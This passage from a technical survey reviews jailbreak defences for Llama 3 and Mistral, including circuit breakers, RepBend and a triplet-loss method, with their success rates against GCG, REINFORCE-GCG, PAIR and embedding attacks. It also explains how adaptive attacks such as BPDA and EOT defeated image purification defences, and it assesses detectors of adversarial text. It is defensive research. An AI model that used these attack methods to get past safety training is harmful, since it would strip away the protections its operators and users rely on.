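Simko and colleagues use two such losses. Let ū be the mean of the new harmful states in the current batch.

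Benign term: max(0, d(b′, b) − d(b′, ū) + 500)

Harmful term: max(0, d(u′, ū) − d(u′, u) + 1500)

The benign term keeps each benign state near its old position and far from the harmful group. The harmful term draws each harmful state towards that group and away from its old position. A third term, the divergence, compares the two models' output probabilities on benign text, as in RepBend, to guard against small shifts in the hidden states that would change the model's ordinary answers. The total is 0.5 times the benign term, 0.4 times the harmful term and 0.9 times the divergence.

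The distance d mixes Euclidean and cosine distance. Cosine distance can't exceed 2, so with margins of 500 and 1,500, the Euclidean part must contribute nearly all of the distance needed to meet them.

Simko and colleagues prove that both earlier losses are special cases of theirs. For circuit breakers, set the distance to ū to zero in both terms and use cosine distance, which is 1 − cos(u′, u), for the remaining harmful one. With a margin of 1, the harmful term becomes

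max(0, 0 − (1 − cos(u′, u)) + 1) = max(0, cos(u′, u)),

which is the circuit-breaker term. RepBend keeps the pull towards ū and has a margin so large that the maximum never takes effect.

| Loss | Benign states: near | Benign states: far from | Harmful states: near | Harmful states: far from | Harmful margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | old position | – | – | old position | 1 |
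| RepBend | old position | – | harmful mean | old position | unlimited |
| Triplet | old position | harmful mean | harmful mean | old position | 1,500 |

The step for RepBend needs care, because S compares harmful states with each other rather than with their mean. For n vectors of length 1 whose mean has length r, the average similarity to each other is (nr² − 1)/(n − 1), and the average similarity to the mean is r. Both rise with r, so the two versions reward the same clustering, but they are different functions and would need different weights. Circuit breakers are also only loosely a "special case", because setting two of the four distances to zero removes the comparison that defines a triplet loss. The table does show that neither earlier method has a term that directly separates benign states from harmful ones.

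The last part of the method is training on hard negatives, which here are harmful states that closely resemble benign ones. Meng and colleagues' hard positives served a similar purpose for classifiers. Llama 3 refuses most plainly worded harmful requests, so its states on those requests reveal little about its states when it complies. Simko and colleagues therefore add a small temporary module during training to produce hard negatives. They replace the module every 30 steps and place each new one at a random layer. The states it produces make up 30% of the harmful examples.

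### Results on Llama 3 8B

Simko and colleagues trained on 10,000 benign and 10,000 harmful examples, then compared their models with the released versions of circuit breakers and RepBend on requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful behaviours. They used two white-box attacks on the input text, GCG and the stronger REINFORCE-GCG, with one attempt on each of 80 behaviours. They also ran a third attack, which alters the input embeddings directly, on 41 behaviours in six settings and kept the most harmful response.

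Two classifiers, the HarmBench classifier and a fine-tuned one called StrongREJECT, determined which responses counted as harmful. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent under each classifier, in that order.

| Defence | REINFORCE-GCG | GCG | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 / 40.0 | 31.3 / 18.8 | 100 / 90.2 |
| Circuit breakers | 13.75 / 3.75 | 2.9 / 1.4 | 90.2 / 29.3 |
| RepBend | 11.25 / 6.25 | 2.9 / 0 | 73.2 / 39.0 |
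| Triplet | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 65.9 / 12.2 |
| Triplet with hard negatives | 3.75 / 2.5 | 0 / 0 | 75.6 / 4.9 |

The results for attacks on the input text are strong. REINFORCE-GCG succeeded on 11 of 80 behaviours against circuit breakers and on none against the triplet defence, and chance is very unlikely to explain that gap. (Zero out of 80 is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%.)

The embedding results are harder to interpret because the two judges disagree. Against the plain triplet defence, the attack succeeded on 27 of 41 behaviours according to HarmBench and on 5 according to StrongREJECT. Adding hard negatives raised the HarmBench count to 31 but lowered the StrongREJECT count to 2, so it isn't clear that they helped. RepBend ranks ahead of circuit breakers under HarmBench but behind them under StrongREJECT.

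The paper's introduction claims that attack success falls from 29% to 5% for embedding attacks and from 14% to 0% for REINFORCE-GCG. The first result is for the version with hard negatives, judged by StrongREJECT, and the second is for the version without them, judged by HarmBench. With the plain triplet defence, embedding attack success falls from 90% to 66% under HarmBench and from 29% to 12% under StrongREJECT. REINFORCE-GCG success falls from 14% to 0% under HarmBench and from 4% to 0% under StrongREJECT. The plain version beats both earlier defences under both judges, but whether embedding attacks appear to almost never succeed depends on the judge.

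### Why the judges disagree

Simko and colleagues think the HarmBench classifier tends to label a response based on its opening words, even if the rest is nonsense. This would be an especially serious problem when evaluating these defences, because they are meant to produce answers that begin to comply and then become incoherent. Simko and colleagues consider StrongREJECT better suited to weak or incoherent answers. It gives a score from 0 to 1, and they count scores above 0.5 as harmful. Since their own definition requires an informative response, StrongREJECT probably comes closer to what they set out to measure.

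But there is some evidence for the higher figures. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) re-tested the two released circuit-breaker models with a stronger embedding attack. The success rate, as scored by the HarmBench judge, rose from 9.6% to 100% on Llama 3 8B and from 15.7% to 100% on Mistral 7B. The researchers read 20 of the responses and found that the judge had wrongly counted one as harmful. Their attack collected up to 20 responses per request, which may have made a coherent one more likely. They add that such attacks are unrealistic against proprietary models, whose embeddings outsiders can't access, and matter mostly for models with public weights.

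The HarmBench classifier can also be too strict. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight evaluators to the same responses from two ordinary chat models attacked with GCG. A human annotator counted 48 of the 1,040 responses as successful attacks. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of these and counted 6 that the annotator had not. Llama 2 looked more vulnerable than Llama 3 under the HarmBench classifier and less vulnerable under OpenAI's moderation tool, while the human labels showed little difference between them. Wan and colleagues distinguish doing what the request asked from producing something that could cause harm. They find that evaluators weigh the two differently, so no fixed correction can convert one evaluator's success rate into another's.

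StrongREJECT also has problems. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit in which people labelled 6,642 responses that the same fine-tuned judge had flagged as harmful. They apparently found only 1,437 of the responses harmful (the paper's counts and percentages disagree, but its description of the ratings supports the counts). Four other judges, including HarmBench's, did little better than chance on a balanced sample. The audit covered only flagged responses, so it can't show how often StrongREJECT misses harmful ones, and it included no defended models. The paper warns that the incoherent output of circuit breakers could make judges even less reliable. Human labels on the triplet defence's responses to the embedding attack would supply the missing evidence, and with 41 behaviours they would not take much work to collect.

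### Attack settings, general ability and Mistral

The six settings of the embedding attack gave very different results. The table shows the average success rate, in per cent, for a single setting, with the lowest and highest rates in brackets.

| Defence | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 38.7 (27–54) | 6.9 (0–12.2) |
| RepBend | 24.5 (2–37) | 8.5 (2.4–19.5) |
| Triplet | 23.8 (17–32) | 2.4 (0–9.8) |
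| Triplet with hard negatives | 24.4 (10–41) | 0.5 (0–2.4) |

A researcher who tested RepBend only in its best setting would report that the attack almost never works. Yousefpour and colleagues had reported a 3.3% success rate for their own embedding attack on Llama 3 8B, also measured with the HarmBench classifier. RepBend and the two triplet defences perform almost equally on average when scored with that classifier, but the triplet defences are clearly better when scored with StrongREJECT.

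Attacks on the plain triplet defence succeeded on at most 32% of behaviours in any one setting, according to the HarmBench judge, but on 65.9% when the attacker could pick the best of six settings for each behaviour. Different settings evidently succeed on different behaviours, and Simko and colleagues acknowledge that more settings or attempts could raise the success rate further.

The triplet loss has a clearer advantage in preserving general ability. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.3% with the triplet defence and to 49.1% with RepBend. On the part of TruthfulQA that requires written answers, the original model scored 46.4%, the triplet defence 45.7% and RepBend 2.1%. RepBend's answers sometimes start well and then turn into meaningless syllables. RepBend's large losses here are hard to reconcile with Yousefpour and colleagues' own tests of the method,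 in which average ability across eight benchmarks fell only from 67.1 to 65.9.

The margin seems to account for much of the improvement over RepBend. Simko and colleagues trained a version without the term that pushes benign states and the harmful mean apart, which is essentially RepBend with margins. It still scored 73.8% on GSM8K, and the embedding attack succeeded on 3 of 41 behaviours by StrongREJECT, compared with 16 for RepBend. With the full triplet loss, the attack succeeded on 5 behaviours by StrongREJECT and 27 by HarmBench, compared with 3 and 32 without the push. These differences are too small and inconsistent to establish Simko and colleagues' claim that the push is important.

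Their other evidence for it is how well the defence carries over to new formats. They translated harmful exchanges into five languages or capitalised letters at random, then compared how far training had moved the hidden states of the altered and unaltered versions. A ratio near 1 means the defence shifts both equally. The average Euclidean ratio under the worst alteration for each behaviour was 0.63 for circuit breakers, 0.70 for RepBend and 0.80 for the triplet defence. But the triplet defence already reached 0.78 without the extra push. The ratio also measures movement of hidden states, which the loss trains, rather than whether the answers were harmful.

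The defence was much weaker on Mistral 7B with the same training settings. Under embedding attacks, the StrongREJECT figures were 34.2% for the triplet defence and 41.5% for circuit breakers, a difference of three behaviours. The order reversed on HarmBench, with 97.6% for the triplet defence and 85.4% for circuit breakers. Simko and colleagues conclude that their method still outperforms circuit breakers on Mistral, but this is true only by StrongREJECT, their preferred judge. They suggest that each architecture may need its own tuning.

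They also list compute as a limitation. One run of REINFORCE-GCG took two GPU-hours, which is why they tested so few behaviours, and training an 8-billion-parameter model with hard negatives took up to 12 hours on one H200 processor. They don't know whether the method would scale to models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They say it isn't guaranteed to stop other attacks, especially ones that act on hidden states, and warn that a defended model may answer incoherently if it treats a harmless request as harmful.

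### Re-tests and follow-ups in 2026

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, tested the released Llama 3 8B models as baselines for their own defence. They averaged the verdicts of three judges, including those from HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Success rates are percentages. PAIR is a black-box attack that rewords the request in ordinary language.

| Defence | Direct request | GCG | PAIR |
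|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 27.7 | 55.1 |
| Circuit breakers | 11.3 | 3.8 | 32.1 |
| RepBend | 0.0 | 0.6 | 38.8 |
| Triplet | 0.0 | 0.4 | 39.8 |
| Triplet with hard negatives | 25.6 | 22.2 | 43.6 |

The plain triplet defence did as well against GCG as Simko and colleagues reported. It also answered 98.0% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 94.8% for the undefended model, so its safety did not come from refusing everything. However, PAIR succeeded against it about 40% of the time, and circuit breakers did better against that attack. Zou and colleagues had hoped that a defence built on harmful outputs would not depend on how the attacker phrased the request, and these figures are evidence against that. If PAIR's rewording leads the model to represent an exchange as benign, the model's hidden states probably never reach the region that training disrupted.

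When Muhamed and colleagues tested the version with hard negatives, it did far worse than in the original paper. It complied with a quarter of their harmful requests even without an attack, which is more than the undefended model did. A fault in the released model or a difference in set-up could be responsible. Until someone explains the gap, the plain version is better supported.

Newer methods have extended the idea to other training problems. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a contrastive loss on hidden states with reinforcement learning, for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It aims to separate safe from unsafe reasoning as well as safe from unsafe answers. On two such models, Luo, Wang and colleagues report average improvements over the originals of 82.1% in reasoning safety and 89.6% in final-response safety.

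*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the opposite error, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The method applies a contrastive loss with margins to the last token's hidden state in the final layer, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that the model wrongly refuses. It gives more weight to the pairs that training has separated least. The two requests in a pair look alike but need different answers, as with the antonym pairs for classifiers.

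## The case for doubt: projection defences for images under stronger attacks

Before circuit breakers collapsed under a stronger attack, many image defences had done the same, including several that move an input onto a learned manifold. These image results are the best reason to distrust high accuracy under attack for text, because TMD takes its method from Defense-GAN and DiffuseDef takes its method from image diffusion models. The results from 2018 and 2019 concern small images and defences that newer methods have replaced, but the newer methods have since failed in much the same way.

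### Adaptive attacks and obfuscated gradients

TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack all predate TMD, and none was designed around how it works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that tests of this kind are not enough. They ask evaluators to design an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. In their white-box setting, the attacker knows the classifier's weights and every step of the defence, but not the random numbers it will draw. They also reject limits on the attacker's computing time. If two defences fail equally often, one that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

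Adaptive attacks matter because a defence can make adversarial examples hard to find without removing them. A white-box attack on an image computes the gradient of the classifier's error, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error, and repeats this many times. A defence has obfuscated gradients if it makes such attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. This can happen in three ways. A step such as rounding has no useful gradient, because a small change from 0.62 to 0.63 disappears when both values round to 0.6. Random changes to the input produce a different gradient every time. In a very long computation, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control.

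Athalye and colleagues list some warning signs. One is that a single large gradient step does more damage than many small ones. Another is that a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more. Allowing bigger changes to the image should also make the attack succeed more often. With no limit, it should always succeed, because the attacker could replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of a 7.

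### Why a projection blocks gradients, and how an evaluator gets round it

An attacker who wants to know how one pixel affects Defense-GAN's final label has to trace its influence through all 200 gradient steps of the defence's inner search and multiply the effects together. If each step shrank the gradient by a tenth, less than a billionth of it would remain (0.9²⁰⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰), and if each step enlarged it by a tenth, it would grow about 190 million times. The search's random starting points also add noise.

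The random sampling in Nguyen and Luu's TMD blocks gradients more completely. With the samples fixed, a tiny change to the embedding almost always leaves the same candidate closest, so the output doesn't change and the gradient is exactly zero.

An evaluator can get round a missing gradient with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence g processes the image before a classifier f sees it. A purifier should change a clean image very little, so g(x) ≈ x, and the evaluator can use

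∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the point g(x).

The attack runs the real defence to get g(x), computes the classifier's gradient there, and applies that gradient to x as though the defence had done nothing. If the defence rounds a pixel from 0.62 to 0.6, for example, the attack uses the gradient at 0.6 to adjust the original 0.62. Each step points slightly the wrong way, so the attack needs more steps, but the errors usually do little harm over many steps.

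For random defences, the evaluator averages the gradient over several draws. This method, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))],

where t is a random transformation and E is the average over draws. Ten draws per step were enough for one defence that switched off random parts of the network.

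In the third method, the attacker adjusts the generator's input z and looks for an adversarial image among the generator's outputs, instead of adjusting the pixels and projecting the result. The gradient then has to pass through the generator only once.

### Seven of nine defences, and two findings on Defense-GAN

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Each defence's developers had claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks circumvented six completely and one partially. The other two held up, and both were forms of adversarial training.

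Two of the seven were projection defences. PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace an image with a more probable one nearby. Its developers had reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. BPDA lowered the accuracy to 9%.

Defense-GAN was the one that partly survived. Its developers had tested a white-box attack that traced gradients through the whole inner search, with no limit on how much it could change the image. The attack fooled the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. Such low success rates for an unlimited attack are one of the warning signs. Athalye and colleagues then ran two separate tests on handwritten digits.

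The first asked whether a perfect projection would be safe. For each image x, they searched for a z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is small when the classifier errs and c sets the balance between the two terms. This attack found an adversarial image among the generator's outputs every time. The average change was 0.0027 per pixel, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier, so keeping the attacker on the learned manifold made the necessary change only about one and a half times as large. A perfect projection would return such an image untouched, and the classifier would get it wrong.

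The actual Defense-GAN resisted these images because its search doesn't return exactly the image it receives. In the second test, BPDA against the complete defence still lowered accuracy to 55%, with changes of at most 0.0051 per pixel. The errors in projection therefore made the defence stronger, although the theory behind projection implies that a more exact search should protect better. Nguyen and Luu's finding that a more thorough search did not improve TMD may have a similar cause.

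### A complete attack and a remedy

*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) closed most of the remaining gap. The researchers also searched the generator's outputs, but for images that would still fool the classifier after Defense-GAN projected them imprecisely. At each step they added random noise of a fixed size to G(z), scored the classifier on 100 noisy versions, and adjusted z to make the average result worse.

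Under the same limit of 0.0051 per pixel, accuracy fell from 55% to 3% with the settings used by Athalye and colleagues, who gave the inner search 20,000 steps. With the original 200 steps, the projection varies more from run to run. This imprecision had protected Defense-GAN, but Jalal and colleagues simulated it by trying several sizes of noise for each image, and accuracy fell to 5%.

They kept the manifold but used it for training. Their "overpowered" attack looks for a pair of generator inputs, z and z′, whose images are nearly the same but receive very different answers from the classifier C:

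maximise L(C(G(z)), C(G(z′))) while ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ stays small,

where L measures the disagreement. Neither image has to come from the training set. The Robust Manifold Defense alternates this attack with ordinary adversarial training, and each time adjusts the classifier so that it gives both images the same answer. The search is easier than usual because z has far fewer numbers than an image has pixels.

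The table shows percentage accuracy on handwritten digits under a white-box attack of 40 gradient steps. TRADES is another form of adversarial training.

| Limit on total change | Ordinary adversarial training | TRADES | Robust Manifold Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.93 | 91.88 | 96.26 |
| 2.5 | 76.09 | 69.59 | 95.21 |

The first row shows a solid gain on an easy dataset. The second is harder to believe. All three models were trained with a limit of 1.5, but when the limit rises by two thirds, this one loses about one point while the other two lose 14 and 22. One of the listed warning signs is that larger changes hardly help the attacker, and the comparison used only a standard attack. The result may be genuine, but it needed testing with an adaptive attack designed for this defence.

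### Errors on the manifold

A better generator would not solve the problem that the first Defense-GAN test revealed, because even a perfect projection leaves the classifier's ordinary generalisation errors in place. In high dimensions, these errors can be very rare and still lie close to almost every input.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, showed this with data whose manifold they knew exactly. The inputs are points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to say which sphere a point is on. They trained a small network on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million more. They then ran a gradient attack that returned to the sphere after every step to stay on the manifold. It still found errors, at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner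 sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

They also proved a limit that holds for any classifier on this task. If it gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. At 99% accuracy and n = 500, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. With one error in a million it is 4.75/22.4, or about 0.21. Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold only doubles the distance. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to this limit, so on this dataset the only way to make them much more robust was to remove nearly all their errors.

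*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that classifies the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, after training on a modest amount of data. The limit also loosens as the number of dimensions falls, and the attack found no errors when the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions. Mabrok's estimate of the number of dimensions in language models' hidden states is well below that, so text may be easier to defend. However, real data do not lie on spheres, and a text classifier that mislabels one news item in twenty gives an attacker many more errors to exploit than the networks in this experiment did.

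### Diffusion purification since 2022

DiffPure, a defence from 2022, replaced the GAN with a diffusion model that takes dozens of denoising steps. Its developers reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).

DiffPure is random and its computation is very long, which are two of the obstacles described above. *DiffAttack* (2023) identifies a third, memory, because computing an exact gradient requires the result of every step. DiffPure's developers therefore used an approximate gradient. Many others relied on BPDA, the method that had exposed the defences of 2018. According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), most developers of such defences considered it the strongest available attack, but it made the newer defences look far better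 than they were. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) found that DiffPure kept 86% accuracy under BPDA but about 42% under an attack with exact gradients.

An attacker can compute exact gradients by storing only the intermediate images and recomputing the rest during the backward pass, which takes about twice as long but keeps memory use constant. *ADBM* (2024) describes an attack of this kind that uses many gradient steps and many random draws. But the details are easy to get wrong. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found faults in all the earlier programs they examined, including time steps that differed slightly between the forward and backward passes because of rounding.

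Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a success, because a randomised defence may classify the same image correctly once and wrongly the next time. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of misclassifying a particular attacked image each time the image is purified. In a single test, the defence succeeds 90% of the time. If the attacker may submit the image ten times and needs only one error, the defence succeeds only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If the defence takes a majority vote over ten purifications, it succeeds more than 99% of the time.

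The table shows how much this matters for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 when each pixel can change by at most 8/255. The studies use somewhat different classifiers and samples of images.

| Evaluation | What counts as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, approximate gradients | One purification | 70.6 |
| Kassis and colleagues | One purification | 48.1 |
| Kassis and colleagues | All of ten purifications | 17.2 |
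| Kassis and colleagues | Majority of ten | 39.5 |
| Du and colleagues | Average of 50 | 42.8 |

In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that a single test ignores the risk that an attacker will resubmit the same input, as a spammer can with a message. Du and colleagues warn, however, that stopping at the first failed purification makes an attack look too strong. When they re-tested images from the DiffAttack method with 50 purifications each, accuracy was 61.6%, whereas DiffAttack's developers had reported 46.9%.

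An accuracy of around 40% is still a large improvement on an undefended classifier, which such attacks reduce to nearly zero. But the new tests cast doubt on the explanation that purification removes the perturbation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, gave the attacker the exact random numbers that the defence would use. If purification really removed the perturbation, the defence should have kept much of its robustness, but it lost most of it. They compared a version that draws random numbers only when adding noise with one that also draws them while removing it. The first version's robustness collapsed once the attacker knew the noise added at the start, and the second's only when the attacker knew both sets of random numbers. Liu and colleagues conclude that these defences work mainly by hiding the best direction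 of attack. Real attackers seldom know the random numbers, so the experiment is better evidence of how the defences work than of what an attacker could achieve.

Two other results from Kassis and colleagues are even worse for the defenders. MimicDiffusion builds a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.7% accuracy under adaptive attack, but the input affected the output only through a second-order gradient, which standard software switches off by default, so the original test had no meaningful gradient to follow. When Kassis's team restored the gradient, accuracy fell to 25.8%, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications. They also designed an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels, which cut DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% under majority voting. That attack limits how different the image looks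 rather than how much each pixel changes, so it does not refute claims about the 8/255 limit.

The computation required remains an obstacle to checking such claims. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports an attack on a weakened diffusion defence with only nine steps, which left an estimated worst-case accuracy of 14.1%. The attack ran at 16 images a day on each A100 processor.

### An autoencoder that has to stay secret

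Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, report much higher figures than any of these. They trained a small autoencoder on clean images, placed it in front of the classifier as a projection, and then did adversarial training with the autoencoder in place. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.45% to 82.20%, almost the same as the 82.34% on unaltered images.

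The paper itself gives the reason for doubt when it states that "the autoencoder must remain undetected by the adversary", because an attacker who knew of it could target the autoencoder and the classifier together. The tests therefore apparently used attacks that ignored the projection, which are not adaptive by the definition above. The autoencoder has only three simple layers, all with usable gradients, so an informed attacker would not even need BPDA.

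The results also show two of the 2018 warning signs. A single-step attack lowered accuracy to 79.21%, while a ten-step attack lowered it only to 82.19%. Images that AutoAttack had prepared against a different network lowered it to 63.96%, compared with 82.20% under the direct attack. A model with the same adversarial training but no autoencoder had 61.94% accuracy on those transferred images. So the autoencoder's gain shrinks from 34 points to 2 when the attack doesn't use the defended model's gradients.

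Li and colleagues suggest choosing the autoencoder at random from a large group and keeping spares in case an attacker discovers it. This might delay an attacker, but it only keeps the autoencoder secret and doesn't make the classifier robust. They also rank their method above DiffPure, whose figures, unlike their own, come from attacks that targeted the purifier, so the comparison is unfair to DiffPure.

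Some developers claim to have met the stricter standard. Yang et al. say in *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis* that their purifier can make a model robust even when attackers know it exists. That is the right claim to make, but DiffPure's first tests were also meant to be adaptive, and their result depended on the quality of the gradients.

### Whether the objection carries over to text

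Defenders of text models can reply that images are a special case, because an attacker can move an image a tiny distance in any direction, including along the generator's range, but has to build a text from real words. If a search like that of Jalal and colleagues found an adversarial point on TMD's manifold, the attacker would still need a sentence with the same meaning as the original and an embedding near that point, and such a sentence may not exist.

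This is a good reply to the claim that text defences must fail as badly as Defense-GAN did. It also weakens the argument from the spheres, where the attacker could reach every point on the surface. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because the attacker needs only one version that works, and even the common test rules allow about 6 × 10³² versions of a typical AG News item.

Gradients are still useful when an attack has to choose words. Meng and colleagues used them to pick real substitute words when generating hard positives for contrastive training. An evaluator could in principle attack a projection defence the same way, using BPDA to approximate the missing gradient and averaging over the random draws.

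Thermometer encoding, one of the 2018 defences, is a partial precedent for text. It turned each pixel into a string of ones and zeros, so the network received only discrete inputs. The developers' own attack, designed for such inputs, left 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce it to zero under the same perturbation limit. The attacker could still choose any pixel value before the encoding, which allows more freedom than choosing among synonyms, so the result shows only that discrete inputs don't protect a model by themselves.

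Kassis and colleagues expect their results to extend to speech and video, which are both continuous signals, but make no prediction about text. Alotaibi and Ahmed, however, argue that researchers can apply several image methods to text, including calculating gradients through a purifier one segment at a time. Their survey lists only four papers that use diffusion models to attack text models, so this work is at a very early stage.

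## Whether adversarial texts lie off the manifold

An attacker who has to build sentences from real words can reach far fewer points than one who can shift pixels. But projection defences for text also need most successful attacks to lie off the manifold, because a projection returns points on the manifold almost unchanged. The main direct evidence that attacks lie off it is one experiment by Nguyen and Luu, which *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* cites as confirming the off-manifold conjecture for text.

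### The distance test

Nguyen and Luu define the distance from an embedding t to the learned manifold as the gap between t and its projection t̂, the point that TMD would pass to the classifier instead:

d(t) = ‖t − t̂‖.

They compared three versions of the IMDB test reviews: the original, a version altered by BERT-Attack, and a version in which they replaced random words with synonyms, changing the same share of words as the attack did on average. With BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, the original and randomly altered reviews had nearly the same distribution of distances from the manifold, while the attacked reviews were clearly farther away. The generator had never seen the test reviews, so memorisation doesn't explain why the originals were close.

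The random swaps are the best part of the design because they test whether any edited text would have an odd embedding, given that a synonym is often slightly wrong for its place. Random swaps are clumsy too, but they left the distances almost unchanged. The number of altered words therefore can't explain the result, and the cause must be related to which edits the attack selects.

However, the control differs from the attack in some ways. BERT-Attack's replacements need not be synonyms, and the attack continues until the label flips, whereas random swaps seldom flip it. Nguyen and Luu also plot the result as curves without quantifying their overlap, so it is hard to say how many attacked reviews fall within the normal range.

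### What the distance depends on

The measured distance to the learned manifold depends on the generator. Replacing InfoGAN with DCGAN, for example, increased the average distance for XLNet by half. Drawing more random candidates shortens the distance. If TMD picks the wrong cluster for an attacked embedding, the distance will be large even when another cluster is close.

Altinisik and colleagues ran a second test that needs no generator. At each layer, they found the main directions in which the embeddings of training texts vary, projected the embeddings of attacked texts onto those directions, and measured the remainder, or error. (If the main directions are the first two of three coordinates, the point (3, 4, 1) has an error of 1.) With TextFooler on AG News, IMDB and Yelp, the average error rose with depth in both BERT and RoBERTa. This extends the evidence to another attack and two more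 datasets. But they report the error only for attacked texts, so the experiment doesn't rule out that unaltered test texts also fit the training directions less well in later layers.

Nguyen and Luu's appendix extends their robustness results to larger encoders, but their distance test still covers only one dataset and one attack. More importantly, neither BERT-Attack nor TextFooler is required to stay near the manifold. Both experiments therefore show where attacks end up without that constraint, but not whether they could have succeeded closer to the manifold.

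### Detectors as further evidence

If adversarial texts lie off the manifold, a detector should be able to identify them from their representations. One measure researchers have tried is local intrinsic dimensionality, which *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) applied to images. It estimates the number of dimensions around a point from how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance, the same growth that Robinson and colleagues measured around tokens. A point that an attack has pushed off the manifold should have an unusually high value.

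Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*, adapted this measure to text and added a detector that combines several distances between representations. The two methods gave the best results to date against word-level and phrase-level attacks on both IMDB and MultiNLI, a set of inference problems, but against character-level attacks only on IMDB.

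The measure also depends on what counts as a point. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) treated each word of a prompt as a point, with the rest of the prompt as its neighbourhood, and found that the average value did not separate adversarial prompts from harmless ones. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, which concerns whole texts. (With images, Athalye and colleagues produced adversarial examples that a detector of this kind passed as benign 97% of the time.)

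Other detectors use a masked language model as a stand-in for the manifold. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* describes one that masks each word in turn, refills the gap with the model's top k suggestions and classifies every refilled copy. For a text of n words, the score is

S = (number of copies whose label differs from the original prediction) / (n × k).

A text of 44 words with three suggestions for each word gives 132 copies. If the label changes for 33 of them, the score is 0.25. The detector flags texts that score above a threshold. Its best accuracy was 98.4% on AG News, 96.7% on IMDB and 90.1% on SST-2. The 2025 successor saves computation by using gradients to skip words that matter little, and it detects attacks about as well.

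The score counts label changes and does not measure distance from the manifold. The rationale is that refilling a gap returns an adversarial text to the manifold but leaves a natural one where it was, which may be true. But any text near the classifier's decision boundary, adversarial or natural, will also change label easily.

### Off the manifold, or only near the boundary

The same doubt applies to the distance test. Suppose again that natural embeddings gather near −1 and +1 on a line, with the boundary between labels at 0. An attack that starts at −1 and stops as soon as the label flips will end just past 0, far from both clusters. A sincere but mixed review might end up there too. Its embedding would look unusual because the review is ambiguous, and a projection would have no original label to restore.

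In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) tested how much detectors depend on this. They let each attack continue after the label had flipped, until the classifier gave the wrong label a probability of at least 0.9 (0.7 for inference problems). The longer search hardly damaged the texts. People rated how well the SST-2 texts kept their original meaning, and the ordinary attacks averaged 3.96 out of 5 and the extended ones 3.90.

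The table shows results for BERT on SST-2 under TextFooler. "Caught" is the percentage of adversarial texts that a detector flags when it is allowed to wrongly flag 10% of natural ones. "Ranking" is the percentage chance that the detector rates a random adversarial text as more suspicious than a random natural one, so guessing would score 50.

| Detector | Caught, ordinary | Caught, extended | Ranking, ordinary | Ranking, extended |
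|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of embeddings | 62.9 | 31.9 | 86.5 | 81.5 |
| Classifier's confidence | 64.0 | 31.2 | 88.0 | 81.9 |
| Perplexity | 31.2 | 41.9 | 72.4 | 80.6 |
| ADDMU | 67.1 | 62.0 | 88.8 | 88.0 |

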